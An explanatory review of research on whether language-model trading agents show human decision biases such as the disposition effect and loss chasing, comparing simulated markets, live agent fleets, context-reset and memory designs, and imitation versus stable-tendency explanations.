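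### Questions about a single sale

The simplest test for a disposition effect in a language model is to ask which of two assets it would sell. Malberg and colleagues describe one asset that has recently gained 10% to 50% and another that has lost a similar amount. They then swap the gain and the loss between the assets, so that a fixed preference for one asset does not appear as bias. But a model that predicts price reversals would also sell the winner both times, so this test cannot distinguish it from a model with a disposition effect.

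In *Large Language Models as Calibrated Measurement Instruments for Behavioral Parameters*, Yee and Koh (2026) asked four models, including GPT-4o and Gemini 2.5 Pro, to make portfolio choices. The models' "disposition ratio" was 0.06 when the prompt described a rational investor and at most 0.21 when it described a biased one, compared with a human benchmark of 1.60.

Yee and Koh interpret 0.06 as almost no effect. However, the benchmark of 1.60 appears to be the share of gains realised divided by the share of losses realised, a ratio that equals 1 when there is no effect. If 0.06 is the same ratio, the models sold losers far more readily than winners. The estimates also differed substantially between two halves of the data, so they are weak evidence either way.

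### A market of twenty copies

In *Dissecting AI Trading*, Ouyang and Sui (2026) let agents build up their own gains and losses. In the basic version, 20 agents running the same model traded one stock for 20 rounds, after three practice rounds. Each agent started with 100 units of cash and four shares. Cash earned 5% interest per round, and a share paid a dividend of 0.4 or 1.0 with equal probability. After the last round, each share converted to 14 units of cash. A share was therefore always worth 14, because its average dividend of 0.7 equaled the interest on 14 units of cash.

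In each round, the agents updated their notes, forecast the price up to ten rounds ahead and submitted orders. The software then picked the price at which the most shares would trade. Fourteen models took part, and some also traded in markets that mixed two models.

Ouyang and Sui tested whether agents were more likely to be net sellers, offering more shares than they bid for, when the last price was above the average price they had paid. The table shows the increase in this likelihood, in percentage points.

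| What the comparison adjusts for | Without the agent's forecasts | With the agent's forecasts |
|---|---|---|
| Differences between agents | 5.0 | 1.6 |
| Differences between agents, rounds and markets | 3.9 | 3.3 |

All four figures are statistically significant. Adding the forecasts removes about two thirds of the effect in the first row but only about 15% in the second.

The forecasts make a general belief in price reversals an unlikely explanation. After a 10% rise in the latest round, the agents' ten-round forecasts were about 4 percentage points higher, so they tended to predict that rises would continue. The adjustment is imperfect, though, because it uses each agent's average forecast over four horizons. An agent that predicts a rise followed by a crash can have the same average as one that predicts no change.

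A more serious problem is that Ouyang and Sui count the original four shares as bought at 14, which is also what a share is worth. An agent that has bought no more shares therefore has a gain exactly when shares are overpriced, and selling is then correct even if the agent expects the price to stay the same. At a price of 18, a share pays 0.7 per round on average, while 18 units of cash earn 0.9. At 12, the share is the better investment. A rational agent would therefore tend to sell with a gain and hold with a loss, and adjusting for its price forecasts would not remove this pattern.

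The adjustments for rounds and markets do not solve the problem, because they remove only what all markets share in a given round and what stays constant in each market across rounds. A better test would compare agents in the same market and round, who would face the same price but have paid different amounts. It would still need to adjust for differences in their cash and shares.

It is unclear how well the agents knew their purchase prices. Ouyang and Sui write that each agent received its own trading history, but the prompt they published lists only the previous round's trades and gives no average purchase price. With that prompt, an agent could react to an older purchase only if its notes mentioned it.

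Ouyang and Sui conclude that the bias persists across all their models, but the table pools the models. In DeepSeek V3's own market the price hardly moved from 14, so its agents had almost no gains or losses to react to.

In further markets, the agents received instructions that encouraged or discouraged the disposition effect. The average price appears to have been 16.96 without these instructions, 15.22 with encouragement and 16.45 with discouragement, and neither change was significant at the 5% level. If a strong disposition effect had been holding prices down in the ordinary markets, discouraging it should have raised them, unless the instruction did not work.

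### Accurate prices and biased traders

*LLM Trading* (Henning, Ojha and colleagues, 2025), an earlier study of almost the same market, was more favorable to language models. It found that they mostly kept prices near 14, while human traders produced large bubbles. The table gives the price's typical distance from 14, measured as root mean squared error.

| Traders | Henning and colleagues | Ouyang and Sui |
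|---|---|---|
| Claude 3.5 Sonnet | 0.7 | 4.3 |
| GPT-4o | 0.9 | 5.3 |
| People (average price across markets) | 20.7 | – |

The same two models priced the stock much less accurately in Ouyang and Sui's version, even though the prompt printed in their paper states that a share is worth exactly 14. The two versions differ in length and wording, and chance may also have played a part because Henning and colleagues ran only three markets per model. In their three markets that mixed all six models, prices stayed near 14 in two and formed a bubble in the third. Language models do less well in other kinds of market. *Competitive Market Behavior of LLMs* (Struski, Swistak and colleagues, 2026) found that prices in double auctions, where traders post offers to buy and to sell, converged more slowly than among people or did not converge at all.

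This does not settle whether individual agents react to purchase prices, which Henning and colleagues did not test. Suppose two traders know that a share is worth its current price of 14. The one who paid 12 is slightly too eager to sell, and the one who paid 16 is slightly too reluctant. Together they offer about as many shares as two unbiased traders would, so the price stays at 14.

Ross, So and colleagues (2026), in *Why Better Models Can Create Riskier Systems*, give a general formula for this. They split each trader's order into a part that responds to the gap between price and true value, and a residual that contains everything else. Any reaction to the purchase price itself would be in the residual. If N traders have residuals with variance σ² and average correlation ρ, then

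variance of the average residual = (1 − ρ)σ²/N + ρσ²

If 20 traders have independent residuals, the variance of their average is 5% of one trader's variance. If the residuals have a correlation of 0.5, it is 52.5%, and adding traders cannot bring it below 50%. Ross and colleagues gave seven models the same 64 trading scenarios and found that about half of a single model's variance would not cancel in the average.

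Copies of one model that had all paid the same price would probably share a disposition effect, so the effect would not cancel out across them. In Ouyang and Sui's market, it could improve pricing. If the price rose above 14, agents that still had their original shares would all have gains and tend to sell, which would push the price down. If it fell below 14, they would all have losses and tend to hold, which would support the price. Prices could therefore be accurate even if every trader had a strong disposition effect.

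### Two fleets of live agents

*What LLM Trading Agents Actually Do in Production* (Barton, Constantakis and colleagues, 2026) gives the most detailed record from outside the laboratory. It describes two fleets of trading agents that a company ran in 2026.

In the first study, 3,505 users each gave an agent real cryptocurrency to trade 12 memecoins, which are joke currencies with very volatile prices. All the agents ran the same Qwen model. For 21 days, the software called each agent about every five minutes, and the agent could buy, sell or do nothing. This produced 7.5 million calls and roughly 300,000 transactions. Users could adjust five sliders and write instructions, but could not pick trades themselves.

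The second fleet started in June and traded perpetual futures, contracts that follow an asset's price and let traders bet more than they deposit. About 100 agents were active at a time. Most accounts held $10,000 in simulated money and traded at live prices.

Barton and colleagues do not report the share of gains and the share of losses that agents realised in either fleet, so they do not measure the disposition effect. They also do not report how often agents reversed a position after a gain or a loss. Some of their other findings are relevant, but the evidence is mixed.

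In the first fleet, 908 agents bought a token on its launch day. Only 82 still held it when Barton and colleagues checked, and 89% of those were at a loss. If a token's price has fallen, nearly everyone who still holds it will be at a loss, whatever made the others sell, so the 89% figure doesn't by itself show that the agents were reluctant to sell losing positions.

Agents in the second fleet seem to do the opposite and fail to sell winners. Of 6,400 closed positions, 43% were up by at least 3% at some point in the 24 hours after they opened, and almost half of those closed at a loss. But the median position in a later sample lasted only about two hours. If the 24-hour window continues after a position closes, some of these gains came too late for the agent to take.

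Barton and colleagues also compared the agents' exits with a simple rule that closed each position after a 2% loss or a 4% gain. The rule did better by an average of 0.39% per position, mostly because it avoided liquidations, in which the exchange closes a position whose losses have used up its deposit. The agents evidently exited poorly, but this comparison does not show how much of the problem was selling winners too early and how much was holding losers too long.

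The record is more informative about bet size. Each extra step on the risk slider raised leverage, the size of a position relative to its deposit, by 0.425. Recent profits and losses had no comparable influence, which is some evidence against loss chasing in this fleet. But Barton and colleagues give no estimate of that influence, so a smaller effect is possible.

### What settings and software explain

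In the second fleet, 128 of the 205 liquidations came from agents that followed price trends and had the trading-frequency slider set to maximum. These agents held about 11% of the positions, and roughly 18% of their positions ended in liquidation. Trend-following agents with lower frequency settings held 411 positions and had no liquidations. Something connected with the users' settings must have mattered, because a general reluctance to accept losses, which liquidations can seem to show, would not produce such a difference.

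Software faults can also keep losing positions open. In one 48-hour period, an error left 24 of 35 new positions without the automatic order meant to limit losses.

In the first fleet, the prompt itself linked selling to the purchase price. *Operating-Layer Controls for Onchain Language-Model Agents Under Real Capital* (Barton, Constantakis and colleagues, 2026) reproduces large parts of the prompt. The prompt showed each agent its average purchase price, unrealised profit and holding time for each token. It allowed a sale only if the token had hit a stop-loss or a profit target, if the original reason for buying no longer held, or if the user's strategy called for it.

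Stop-losses and profit targets are normally measured from the purchase price, so an agent that uses them is following instructions when its choices depend on history. Suppose its target is a 10% gain and its stop-loss is a 30% loss. If the price moves up and down at random in small steps, the position will reach the target first 75% of the time, and the agent will appear to sell winners quickly and hold on to losers. Swapping the two limits would produce the opposite pattern from the same model. The prompt also required a wait of about 40 minutes before buying back a token, so even a count of quick reversals would partly reflect this rule.

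The wording of the prompt also affected how agents handled losses. In tests before launch, one token crashed shortly before the game eliminated it, and agents placed 4,938 sell orders in three hours even though the token's holders were due compensation. The prompt had described the crash prominently, and Barton and colleagues fixed the problem by explaining the compensation first.

In the second fleet, the software most clearly affected which assets agents bought. The prompt listed the three assets with the largest recent gains. Agents chose the third-ranked asset 1.75 times as often as would be expected from the fourth-ranked one, which was not listed.

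Some agents attached automatic exit orders to their positions, and Barton and colleagues found no abandoned plans in 131 such exits. In contrast, the human traders studied by Heimer and colleagues often moved their loss limits once they were losing. The agents may have been more consistent than these traders, but it is unclear how easily they could have changed their orders.

### What live trading adds

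Real trading exposes agents to fees, delays and opponents that simulations can leave out. The second fleet's simulated accounts always traded at the displayed price and never paid the regular funding charges that holders of perpetual futures normally exchange. *The Control Layer Behind Rule-Following Agents Trading Across Market Conditions* (2026) covers 2,627 positions, but only 483 involved real orders. It also describes Alpha Arena, a contest in which six models each traded $10,000 of real money with the same software. This shared setup makes the models easier to compare but does not isolate the effect of a model's earlier gains and losses.

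Real stakes may not change an agent's attitude to losses, because the money belongs to the user and an agent given identical prompts cannot tell a simulated account from a real one. Real money may affect trading more through users, who choose the agent's settings and can change them after a week of losses.

Live records are also much longer than experimental ones. Some agents in the first fleet made more than 6,000 decisions in a row, while the simulated markets ran for 20 or 30 rounds. But thousands of agents trading the same few assets on the same days face largely the same market conditions. Barton and colleagues found that treating each position in the second fleet as independent made their margins of error about 2.5 times too small.

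When an agent sells a token that has risen 30%, it may be reacting to its gain, following a profit target, obeying its user or responding to news that the price reflects. Replaying stored prompts can separate these explanations. Barton and colleagues replayed 416 situations from the second fleet to compare models. In one version, they required the model to trade and ran each situation three times. Claude Fable 5 changed its choice of asset or direction between runs in 35% of situations, and the two Qwen models did so in about 90% to 95%, so a single trade is very weak evidence of what caused it.

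A replay could test for the disposition effect by changing only the purchase price and the figures that depend on it. The researcher would first remove the rules about stop-losses and profit targets, and make the listed past trades match the new price. Suppose the agent then sold a $100 token more often when the prompt gave its purchase price as $80 than when it gave $120. If this held over enough runs to rule out chance, neither the market nor the user's instructions could explain the difference.

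## Fresh contexts compared with persistent memory

An agent can't react to the price it paid for something if the software stops showing it that price. Deleting the history would also work for other kinds of history-dependent choice, and developers already delete old text during long tasks to save space in the context window. But that text may include evidence the agent has gathered and plans it is still carrying out.

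### Ways of handling the past

Suppose an agent started with $100 and planned to stop if its balance fell to $50. It has lost four $10 bets on a coin that may be biased. What it reads before the fifth bet depends on the design.

| Design | What the model reads |
|---|---|
| Full transcript | The plan, all four bets and results, and any reasoning the software has kept |
| Sliding window of two turns | The last two losses and the balance of $60 |
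| Summary | "Four tosses, no wins. Balance $60. Plan: stop at $50." |
| Written lesson | "After several losses, bet less." |
| Complete reset | The rules and the balance of $60 |

Developers can also make several independent calls and take the most common answer. They can combine this with any design in the table because it changes the number of calls, not their contents.

Some resets keep the agent's transcript. The benchmark LongDS-Bench, for example, resets the agent's code environment, so it doesn't test how an agent chooses without a record of its past. If a developer instead deletes the transcript but keeps the agent's files, a half-finished program may still reveal much of what the agent did.

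### Votes and plans

If each of five independent samples chooses well 70% of the time, the chance that at least three of them do so is

10 × 0.7³ × 0.3² + 5 × 0.7⁴ × 0.3 + 0.7⁵ ≈ 0.84

If five samples are each right 70% of the time and make their mistakes independently, the majority is right about 84% of the time. But a model could also average 70% by being right in every run on 70% of problems and wrong in every run on the rest. The five samples would then always agree, and the majority would still be right only 70% of the time.

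Voting can make a shared bias worse. Suppose the losses in a transcript raise an agent's betting rate from 50% to 60%. If five calls read that transcript, the majority bets 68% of the time, so voting increases the effect from 10 percentage points to 18. To remove the effect, the developer has to remove the losses from each call's context.

Fresh calls also have trouble coordinating. For example, a program can store dates as text or as numbers, as long as every part uses the same format. If two fresh calls write one part each and pick a format at random, they clash half the time. With ten parts, all ten agree only once in 512 attempts on average. Voting on each part separately doesn't help, because the majority of a set of random picks is also random.

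A one-line note recording the first choice of format would prevent the clash. Letting each call read the existing code would also work, because the format would then be part of the current situation. An intention to stop betting at $50 isn't recorded in the agent's surroundings in this way, so it lasts only if it is in the transcript or in notes. A reset agent also forgets the trades it has made, which matters if someone is trying to exploit it.

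### Past errors that cause new ones

In some tasks, nearly all of the history is useless. Sinha, Arun and colleagues (2025), in *The Illusion of Diminishing Returns*, gave models a list of words with a number for each. On every turn they named a word, and the model had to add that word's number to a running total. The model needed only the list, the new word and the previous total.

A model that got 99% of turns right throughout would have an even chance of completing 69 turns without a mistake. Qwen3-32B was almost perfect on the first turn, but fewer than half of its runs were still error-free after 15 turns. Its accuracy per turn fell as the task went on.

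To find out why, Sinha and colleagues gave the models made-up histories with different shares of wrong totals. They counted a new total as right if it followed correctly from the previous one, even if the previous one was wrong, so earlier errors should not have mattered. But the more errors a history contained, the less accurate the models were on turn 100. Errors lowered accuracy even in models with more than 200 billion parameters, which were nearly perfect after an error-free history of the same length, so the length of the transcript can't be the whole explanation.

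Showing Gemma 3 12B only its most recent turns improved its performance, and shorter windows worked better. A shorter window contains fewer errors and less text, and both differences may have contributed. Dropping the earlier turns removed nothing important, because the latest total sums up everything before it. Taking a majority vote on each turn helped the same model only marginally.

Training models to reason before answering made a larger difference. Qwen3 models trained this way were as accurate on turn 100 when every earlier total was wrong as when the totals were right. Sinha and colleagues suggest two reasons: the training rewards success at the task over continuing the text, and the software removes old reasoning between turns. They did not separate the effects of the two. Ordinary models prompted to write out their steps were still affected by earlier errors.

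When the researchers removed the earlier reasoning from the ordinary models' transcripts, those models stopped reasoning altogether, probably because they were copying what now looked like a series of answers without reasoning. Trimming a transcript can therefore affect a model's behavior much as a planted history does.

Sinha and colleagues also read records of failed runs on three agent benchmarks and estimated that 20% to 48% of the failures involved a similar build-up of mistakes. They judged this in hindsight, and some of those agents may have kept failing because the task was hard.

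### Searches that start again

*AgentSwing* (Feng, Su and colleagues, 2026) compares the designs more directly, using long web searches. Agents had up to 400 turns to answer each question. Once the transcript filled a set share of the context window, the software kept only the last five turns, replaced the transcript with a summary, or discarded everything except the question. A baseline agent kept its full transcript and failed if it ran out of room. The table shows the percentage of correct answers on 200 questions from BrowseComp, a test of finding obscure facts online.

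| Design | GPT-OSS-120B | DeepSeek-V3.2 | Tongyi DeepResearch 30B |
|---|---|---|---|
| Full transcript | 39.5 | 43.5 | 48.0 |
| Last five turns | 52.5 | 52.0 | 53.0 |
| Summary | 48.0 | 48.5 | 55.0 |
| Complete reset | 50.5 | 58.0 | 58.0 |

With 200 questions, differences of a few points could be due to chance, but the complete reset beat the full transcript by at least 10 points with every model.

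Feng and colleagues split the success rate into the chance that an agent finishes with an answer and the chance that a finished answer is right. Suppose one agent finishes 90% of questions and gets half of those right, for a score of 45%, while another finishes 75% but gets 76% of those right, for a score of 57%. Agents with full transcripts were usually more like the first, and agents that reset their context were more like the second.

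An agent that resets is less likely to finish any one attempt, but it gets several. If each independent attempt has a 30% chance of producing an answer, four attempts have a 76% chance of producing at least one.

The higher accuracy might mean old search results mislead the model. When Feng and colleagues compared only questions that the agents finished under every setting, accuracy still fell as the permitted context grew. But resetting also abandons attempts that go on too long, so the final answer tends to come from an attempt that found something quickly. An agent with a full transcript may have to answer from a search that went badly. The comparison doesn't separate the gain from removing misleading text from the gain from starting again.

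Web search is also an easy test of resets, because an agent can usually find a discarded page again. On Humanity's Last Exam, a set of difficult academic questions, the three designs changed scores by only −0.6 to +3.3 points compared with keeping the full transcript.

AgentSwing scored highest, with 60% to 62.5% on the BrowseComp questions. It applies all three designs, continues each version for a few turns and has the model pick one. The best design may therefore depend on how the search is going, although AgentSwing also had the advantage of choosing among several continuations.

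### A fresh review of finished work

A model can review its work in the session that produced it or in a fresh context. Song (2026), in *Cross-Context Review*, compared the two by having Claude Opus 4.6 review 30 pieces of code, documentation and presentation scripts, each with five planted errors. Song scored the reviews with F1, which combines the share of planted errors found with the share of reported problems that were planted errors.

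The first version of the paper, from March 2026, reported that fresh reviews were better than every alternative tested. Song later could not verify one of the three runs of ordinary same-session review, because most of its text also appeared in the script that had written the result files. Without that run, fresh reviews scored 28.6% and same-session reviews 27.1%, which is not a significant difference (p = 0.26). The difference would have been significant if the run had been included.

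An October reanalysis, *When Does a Second Model Help?* (Song, 2026), also found no significant advantage. It has the same author and reuses the same records, so it is a correction, not an independent replication.

One result from the original study still holds. A second review in the same session scored 21.7%, significantly worse than a fresh review, and a larger share of the problems it reported were false alarms. But the same-session reviews were in Korean and the fresh ones in English, so the transcript may not be the only reason for the gap.

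The reanalysis also offers some evidence that fresh calls of the same model tend to miss the same errors. Two fresh reviews by Claude found 42.7% of the planted errors between them, while one by Claude and one by GPT-5.4 found 56.7%. However, the mixed pair did not do significantly better than two reviews by GPT-5.4, so GPT-5.4 may simply be the better reviewer on this test.

### Lessons written after bad luck

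Some agents write lessons after each task and read them before the next one. A reset that keeps these lessons may also keep the effects of chance. *Lessons from Luck* (Nakayashiki, 2026) tested this with 256 invented tasks, such as exporting data or sending invoices. Each task had two tools that cost the same. In a log of earlier runs, the better tool had succeeded in 80% to 93% of at least 180 runs, and the other in 50% to 70%.

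In the main test, a scripted agent chose the better tool, which then failed by chance. A model wrote a lesson from that run, following instructions adapted from ReasoningBank, a published memory system. In a fresh context, the same model then chose a tool for the next run. Its context contained the log, the result of the previous run, and either the lesson or an irrelevant note.

Across 11 models, agents chose the worse tool first in 11.6% of cases with the lesson and 0.4% with the irrelevant note. One failure should hardly matter against a log this long. In a sample task, the better tool had succeeded in 202 of 240 runs, and one more failure would lower its success rate from 84.2% to 83.8%, still well above the other tool's 60.4%.

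Switching could still be sensible if the failure meant that the better tool had broken. In half the tasks, the log included a statement that failures were independent, which rules this out. The lesson's effect was about 4 percentage points in those tasks and 18 in the others, so most of it appeared where caution could partly justify switching, but the lesson gave the model no new facts in either case.

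The prompt described the notes only as coming from earlier runs, so the model may have treated the lesson as based on wider experience than it was. The lesson also mentioned the failure a second time. Nakayashiki did not test a note that mentioned the failure again without giving advice, so the experiment can't separate the effect of the advice from that of the repetition.

With the lesson, Qwen 3.8 Max chose the worse tool 39.1% of the time and DeepSeek V4 Pro 27.7%, while Claude Opus 5.5, Claude Sonnet 5.5 and GPT-6.1 Sol never did. In three examples that Nakayashiki prints, the lesson was to switch tools after an error during a run, and the model applied it to its first choice in the next run.

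Asking the writer to judge the decision only by what the agent had known beforehand reduced the rate from 11.6% to 7.5%. Using the same instruction for successes and failures, with the option of saying that nothing needed to change, reduced the rate to 3.1%. Neither change clearly helped Mistral Large 4. All the failures in the experiment were uninformative, so these instructions might also stop a model from learning that a tool has broken.

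Good luck had almost no effect on which tool the models chose. When the worse tool had succeeded by luck, models chose it again in 0.4% of cases with the lesson and 0.3% with the irrelevant note. This may be because the log contained evidence against the worse tool regardless of how the last run went.

### Trading with and without written memory

In *LiveMACE* (Zhao, Fu and colleagues, 2026), five models traded simulated accounts at live prices for 30 days. Each model had one account with a memory, where the agent could store general trading rules and search for them later, and one without. Agents without the memory still kept their positions and could look up their recent decisions and profits, so the experiment tests the effect of written rules rather than of access to the past.

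The table compares total returns and tail losses, which are the average returns over the worst 5% of hours.

| Model | Return without memory | Return with memory | Tail loss without memory | Tail loss with memory |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.4 | +3.45% | +1.99% | −0.41% | −0.28% |
| DeepSeek-V3.2 | −0.12% | +1.78% | −0.45% | −0.05% |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | +3.46% | +2.14% | −0.66% | −0.61% |
| Grok 4.20 | −2.07% | +0.84% | −1.10% | −0.27% |
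| Qwen3-Max | +6.83% | +0.33% | −0.70% | −0.32% |

Accounts with memory had smaller tail losses in all five pairs but lower returns in three. If memory made no difference and the pairs were independent, all five tail losses would differ in the same direction one time in 16. Each model had only one account of each kind, so it is also unclear how much two identical accounts would have differed by chance.

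Smaller positions could explain both patterns. Returns ranged from 0.33% to 2.14% with memory and from −2.07% to 6.83% without it. With memory, DeepSeek's account never fell more than 0.13% below its previous high, which suggests that it held mostly cash.

A few cautious rules might be enough to produce this. GPT-5.4 searched its memory 332 times but stored only one rule, to avoid chasing Bitcoin and Ether when they were near recent highs. The results don't show whether such rules reflected good evidence or a few unlucky trades. A third account, given a cautious rule from someone else, would help show whether the agent's own experience mattered.

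Memories from an unrelated setting should not affect a choice. In *Shachi* (Kuroki, Tian and colleagues, 2025), GPT-4o-mini agents kept their memories of a simulated social network or economy while taking the bias tests by Malberg and colleagues. Compared with agents that started with an empty memory, those from the social network favoured their own group more and had a stronger preference for immediate rewards, while those from the economy valued what they already owned more highly and were less averse to losses.

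Kuroki and colleagues suggest that the agents had learned these attitudes in their earlier surroundings. But they ran the experiment only three times. They also did not include neutral memories of similar length, so some of the shifts may come from having a long text in the prompt, whatever it describes.

### A full record that the model barely uses

Keeping the whole history doesn't guarantee that a model will learn from it. Horowitz and Plonsky (2025), in *LLM Agents Display Human Biases but Exhibit Distinct Learning Patterns*, had GPT-4o mini and Gemini 1.5 Flash choose between two options 100 times. After each choice, the model saw what both options had paid. In the chat format, earlier rounds remained as separate messages. In the other format, every prompt also listed all past choices and payoffs. Both formats gave the model the full history, so the experiment compares ways of presenting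 it.

In one task, option B gave 8 points whenever option A gave 6, and both gave nothing the rest of the time, so B was never worse. Gemini chose B 67% of the time in the chat format and 96% with the list, while GPT chose it 59% and 77% of the time. The list did not always help. In another task, the better option usually lost 1 point but sometimes won 10, and GPT chose it less often with the list (33%) than in the chat format (49%).

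In both formats, the models relied heavily on the latest round. On average, 78% to 91% of their choices matched the option that had just paid more, compared with 67% for people. The two options' average payoffs would probably have been more useful to these models than a list of 100 rounds. The models are old, though, and newer ones may use long records better.

### When a summary is enough

A summary s can replace a transcript h without losing evidence if, for every action a and outcome x,

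P(x | a, s) = P(x | a, h)

Statisticians call a summary sufficient if, once the agent knows it, the rest of the transcript doesn't change the agent's predictions. The numbers of wins and losses are sufficient if a coin's chance of winning never changes, but not if someone may have swapped the coin halfway through, because then the order of the results also matters.

The summary also has to include the agent's resources, what the user wants and any plan still in force. It helps to include the reason for the plan too. An agent that planned to stop at $50 because it needs the money for rent should keep to that limit even if it learns that the coin is fair. If it chose the limit only because it suspected the coin was unfair, it can reconsider.

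The wording of the summary matters too. "No wins in four tosses" gives the evidence about the coin without mentioning the lost $40. For tools, "202 successes in 241 runs" is harder to misread than advice to switch after an error. Nakayashiki proposes testing a factual note of this kind. Where possible, ordinary software should calculate the balance and the counts, because a model that writes the summary has read the whole history, which may bias what it writes.

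Of these designs, only a complete reset removes everything irrelevant from the transcript, but it also removes the evidence and plans. It suits tasks where the current situation shows everything important or the agent can easily find the evidence again. A sliding window is a poor way to prevent loss chasing because it deletes the oldest text first, so it may remove the limit the agent set at the start and keep its most recent losses.

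For an agent with commitments to keep, a short factual summary is usually the better choice. A developer can test a summary by running the agent once with it and once with the full transcript, then comparing the agent's choices. If the choices differ, either the summary leaves out something important or something in the transcript is affecting the agent when it should not. Adding the missing facts to the summary one at a time can show which.

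## Do the biases come from imitating people or from the agent itself?

Knowing where a bias came from helps predict what an agent will do in other settings, though a developer can stop a biased choice by editing the agent's history without knowing its origin. If a model raises its bets after losses because gamblers in its training text do so, it may behave quite differently when it buys parts for a factory. If training has given it a general tendency to chase losses, it could also chase them when buying parts.

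### The two views and their predictions

According to the imitation view, language models pick up these biases in pretraining, the first stage of training, when they learn to predict text. Much of that text is by or about people. A transcript with four losses in a row, for example, resembles many stories about gamblers, in which the next bet is often larger. A model that predicts such text well will tend to write a larger bet too, even if it has never read about an experiment on loss chasing. This would explain why models have biases that no developer wanted.

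On the disposition view, training has given the model a stable tendency of its own, which appears across tasks, wordings and roles. The best evidence for this view is behaviour that people rarely show. Qwen 3 14B, for example, picked the same letter almost every time when both letters stood for the same portfolio. Few people would do that, so imitating people is an unlikely explanation.

| Change to the experiment | Prediction if the model imitates people | Prediction if the tendency is stable |
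|---|---|---|
| Disguise a famous experiment | The bias remains if people would show it in the new story | The bias remains |
| Give the model another persona | The bias follows the persona | The bias changes little |
| Replace the story with bare numbers | The bias weakens or disappears | The bias remains |
| Train the model further | The bias changes mainly in situations like those in the new training | The bias changes in all tasks together, or in none |

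A third possibility is that the model is repeating a published result, in which case disguising the experiment should remove the bias. This may explain why gpt-oss-120B conformed in Bose's version of the Asch experiment, but naming the experiment did not produce a sunk-cost effect.

An agent could also copy the betting in its current prompt. Lee and colleagues put a sample game with rising bets in some slot-machine prompts and a cautious one in others. The rising example clearly raised bankruptcy in only one of six cases. Two of the six are weak evidence because no game ended in bankruptcy after either example. Their separate test of Llama 3.1 8B is more informative. The model went bankrupt in about 82% of games with free stakes and about a fifth of games with fixed stakes, whichever example it saw. This counts against copying from the prompt as the main cause of Llama's bankruptcies, but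 the model could still be imitating gamblers from its training text.

### Rich stories and bare numbers

*An Analysis of AI Decision Under Risk* (Payne, 2025) tested whether models take more risk in stories about avoiding losses than in stories about making gains. In each story, five models, including GPT-4o, o3 and Claude Sonnet 4, chose between a certain half point, a 50% chance of one point, and a 25% chance of two points. All three options are worth half a point on average. The table shows how often the models chose either of the two risky options.

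| Story | Risky choices when facing losses | Risky choices when facing gains |
|---|---|---|
| Championship game | 92% | 11% |
| Border dispute | 75% | 33% |
| Maritime crisis | 76% | 45% |
| Trade route | 12% | 18% |
| Business merger | 34% | 38% |
| Career change | 12% | 57% |

Neither a general tendency to gamble when losing nor reciting prospect theory would produce the reversal in the career story. Payne concludes that the models have absorbed habits of judgement from language, and that different kinds of story bring out different habits. A French translation of the border dispute gives this some support, since the models chose military escalation in 6% of the French loss stories and in none of the English ones.

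However, the two versions of a story often differ in more than wording. In one version of the championship story, the score is tied, so a certain half-point lead should win the title. In the other, the team trails by 15 points with two minutes left, and playing safe means accepting defeat. A coach who cares only about winning has good reason to play safe in the first and attack in the second, so the largest effect in the table may reflect sensible choices rather than a bias.

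Payne then gave GPT-4o and o3 the same choices in mathematical notation, with no story. GPT-4o called the options equally good in 196 of 200 trials and o3 in all 200, whether the starting point was below the reference level or at it. This does little to show that the bias is in the language, because the prompt also defined the value of a change as its size and asked for the action with the highest expected value. Those instructions require risk neutrality, so someone who hated losses would give the same answer if they did the sum correctly.

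When Payne made the models pick one option anyway, they always picked the certain one. The starting point made no difference, so they might have a stable preference for certainty. o3 described the risk-free option as a natural way to break the tie. But the certain option was always listed first, so its position may have contributed.

Ge, Zhang and Vorobeychik (2026) offer a better test of bare numbers in *Mind the (DH) Gap!*. They gave 20 models and 360 people pairs of plain lotteries, worded as gains or losses, and varied the order. They compared the choices with those of an agent that always takes the higher expected payoff.

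The leading models fell into two groups. The choices of reasoning models such as GPT-5.1 and DeepSeek-R1 correlated at 0.86 to 1 with those of the payoff maximiser, and neither order nor gain-loss wording affected them much. For conversational models such as GPT-4.1, the correlations were below 0.5, and both order and wording affected their choices strongly.

Neither group of models was close to people. The highest correlation between a leading model and the human participants was 0.42, for Claude Haiku 4.5. With the story removed, gain-loss wording had almost no effect on one group but affected the other, the conversational models, considerably more than it affected people. This pattern is hard to explain as simple imitation of people. However, the test used only three basic pairs of lotteries, and they resembled classic problems on which people depart from expected value.

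In Payne's stories, by contrast, the reasoning models were as susceptible to framing as the others. This may be because Payne's options all had the same expected value, so calculating it gave a model no reason to prefer one, and the framing could still affect its choice. In Ge and colleagues' lotteries, the expected payoffs differed, so a model could choose by calculating them. Payne estimates that o3 calculated expected values in about 85% of its military decisions, yet it took significantly more risk when facing losses in two of the three English military stories. A reasoning model that looks unbiased when one option is clearly better may still be biased when the options are close in value.

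Ge and colleagues also replaced the stated odds with a list of 20 or 100 simulated payoffs. Every leading model then behaved less like a payoff maximiser, with a large shift in the conversational models, while people behaved more like one. The payoffs were not the model's own wins and losses, so the shift is not loss chasing. Part of it may arise because 20 results give only a rough picture of the odds. Still, showing a model past results can bring out biases that stating the odds does not.

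### Humanlike answers without humanlike patterns

A model can match people's answers to one question but differ from them once the question changes. *Probing Outcome-Level Resemblance and Mechanism-Level Alignment in LLM Risk Decisions* (Huang, Chen and colleagues, 2026) showed this with the St. Petersburg game. Someone tosses a fair coin until it lands heads. The prize is $2 if that happens on the first toss, $4 on the second, $8 on the third, and so on. Each possible toss adds $1 to the expected payoff (1/2 × $2, then 1/4 × $4, and so on), so the expected payoff is infinite, but people usually offer only a small sum to play.

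At temperature zero, 25 of the 28 models also gave a finite price, and the median was $20. At temperature 0.7, 26 did, and the median was $10.

Huang and colleagues then limited the game to 20 tosses, which reduces the expected payoff to $21. At one temperature, 25 models now made offers close to this figure, and at the other, 26 did. The shorter game never pays more than the full one. Their payoffs differ only if the first 20 tosses are all tails, which happens less than once in a million games. A model that offers $10 for the full game should therefore offer no more than $10 for the shorter one, but at the higher temperature, at least a dozen models must have raised their offers.

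One explanation is that the models were drawing on two kinds of text. Discussions of the famous paradox mention small offers, while the shortened game reads like an exercise with a correct answer. The models would then be imitating people both times, a cautious player in the original game and someone solving an exercise in the shortened one. The imitation view is hard to refute because almost any answer resembles something that somebody has written. It can be tested only if its proponents specify in advance whom the model will imitate.

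The researchers also tested a simple persona by adding "Imagine you are a human" to the prompts. At temperature zero, across four variations of the game, 73 of 112 response patterns stayed in the same category and 23 became more humanlike. This is some evidence that tendencies persist across roles, although a one-sentence persona is weak. No human participants answered the same prompts, so the categories rely on earlier research about people.

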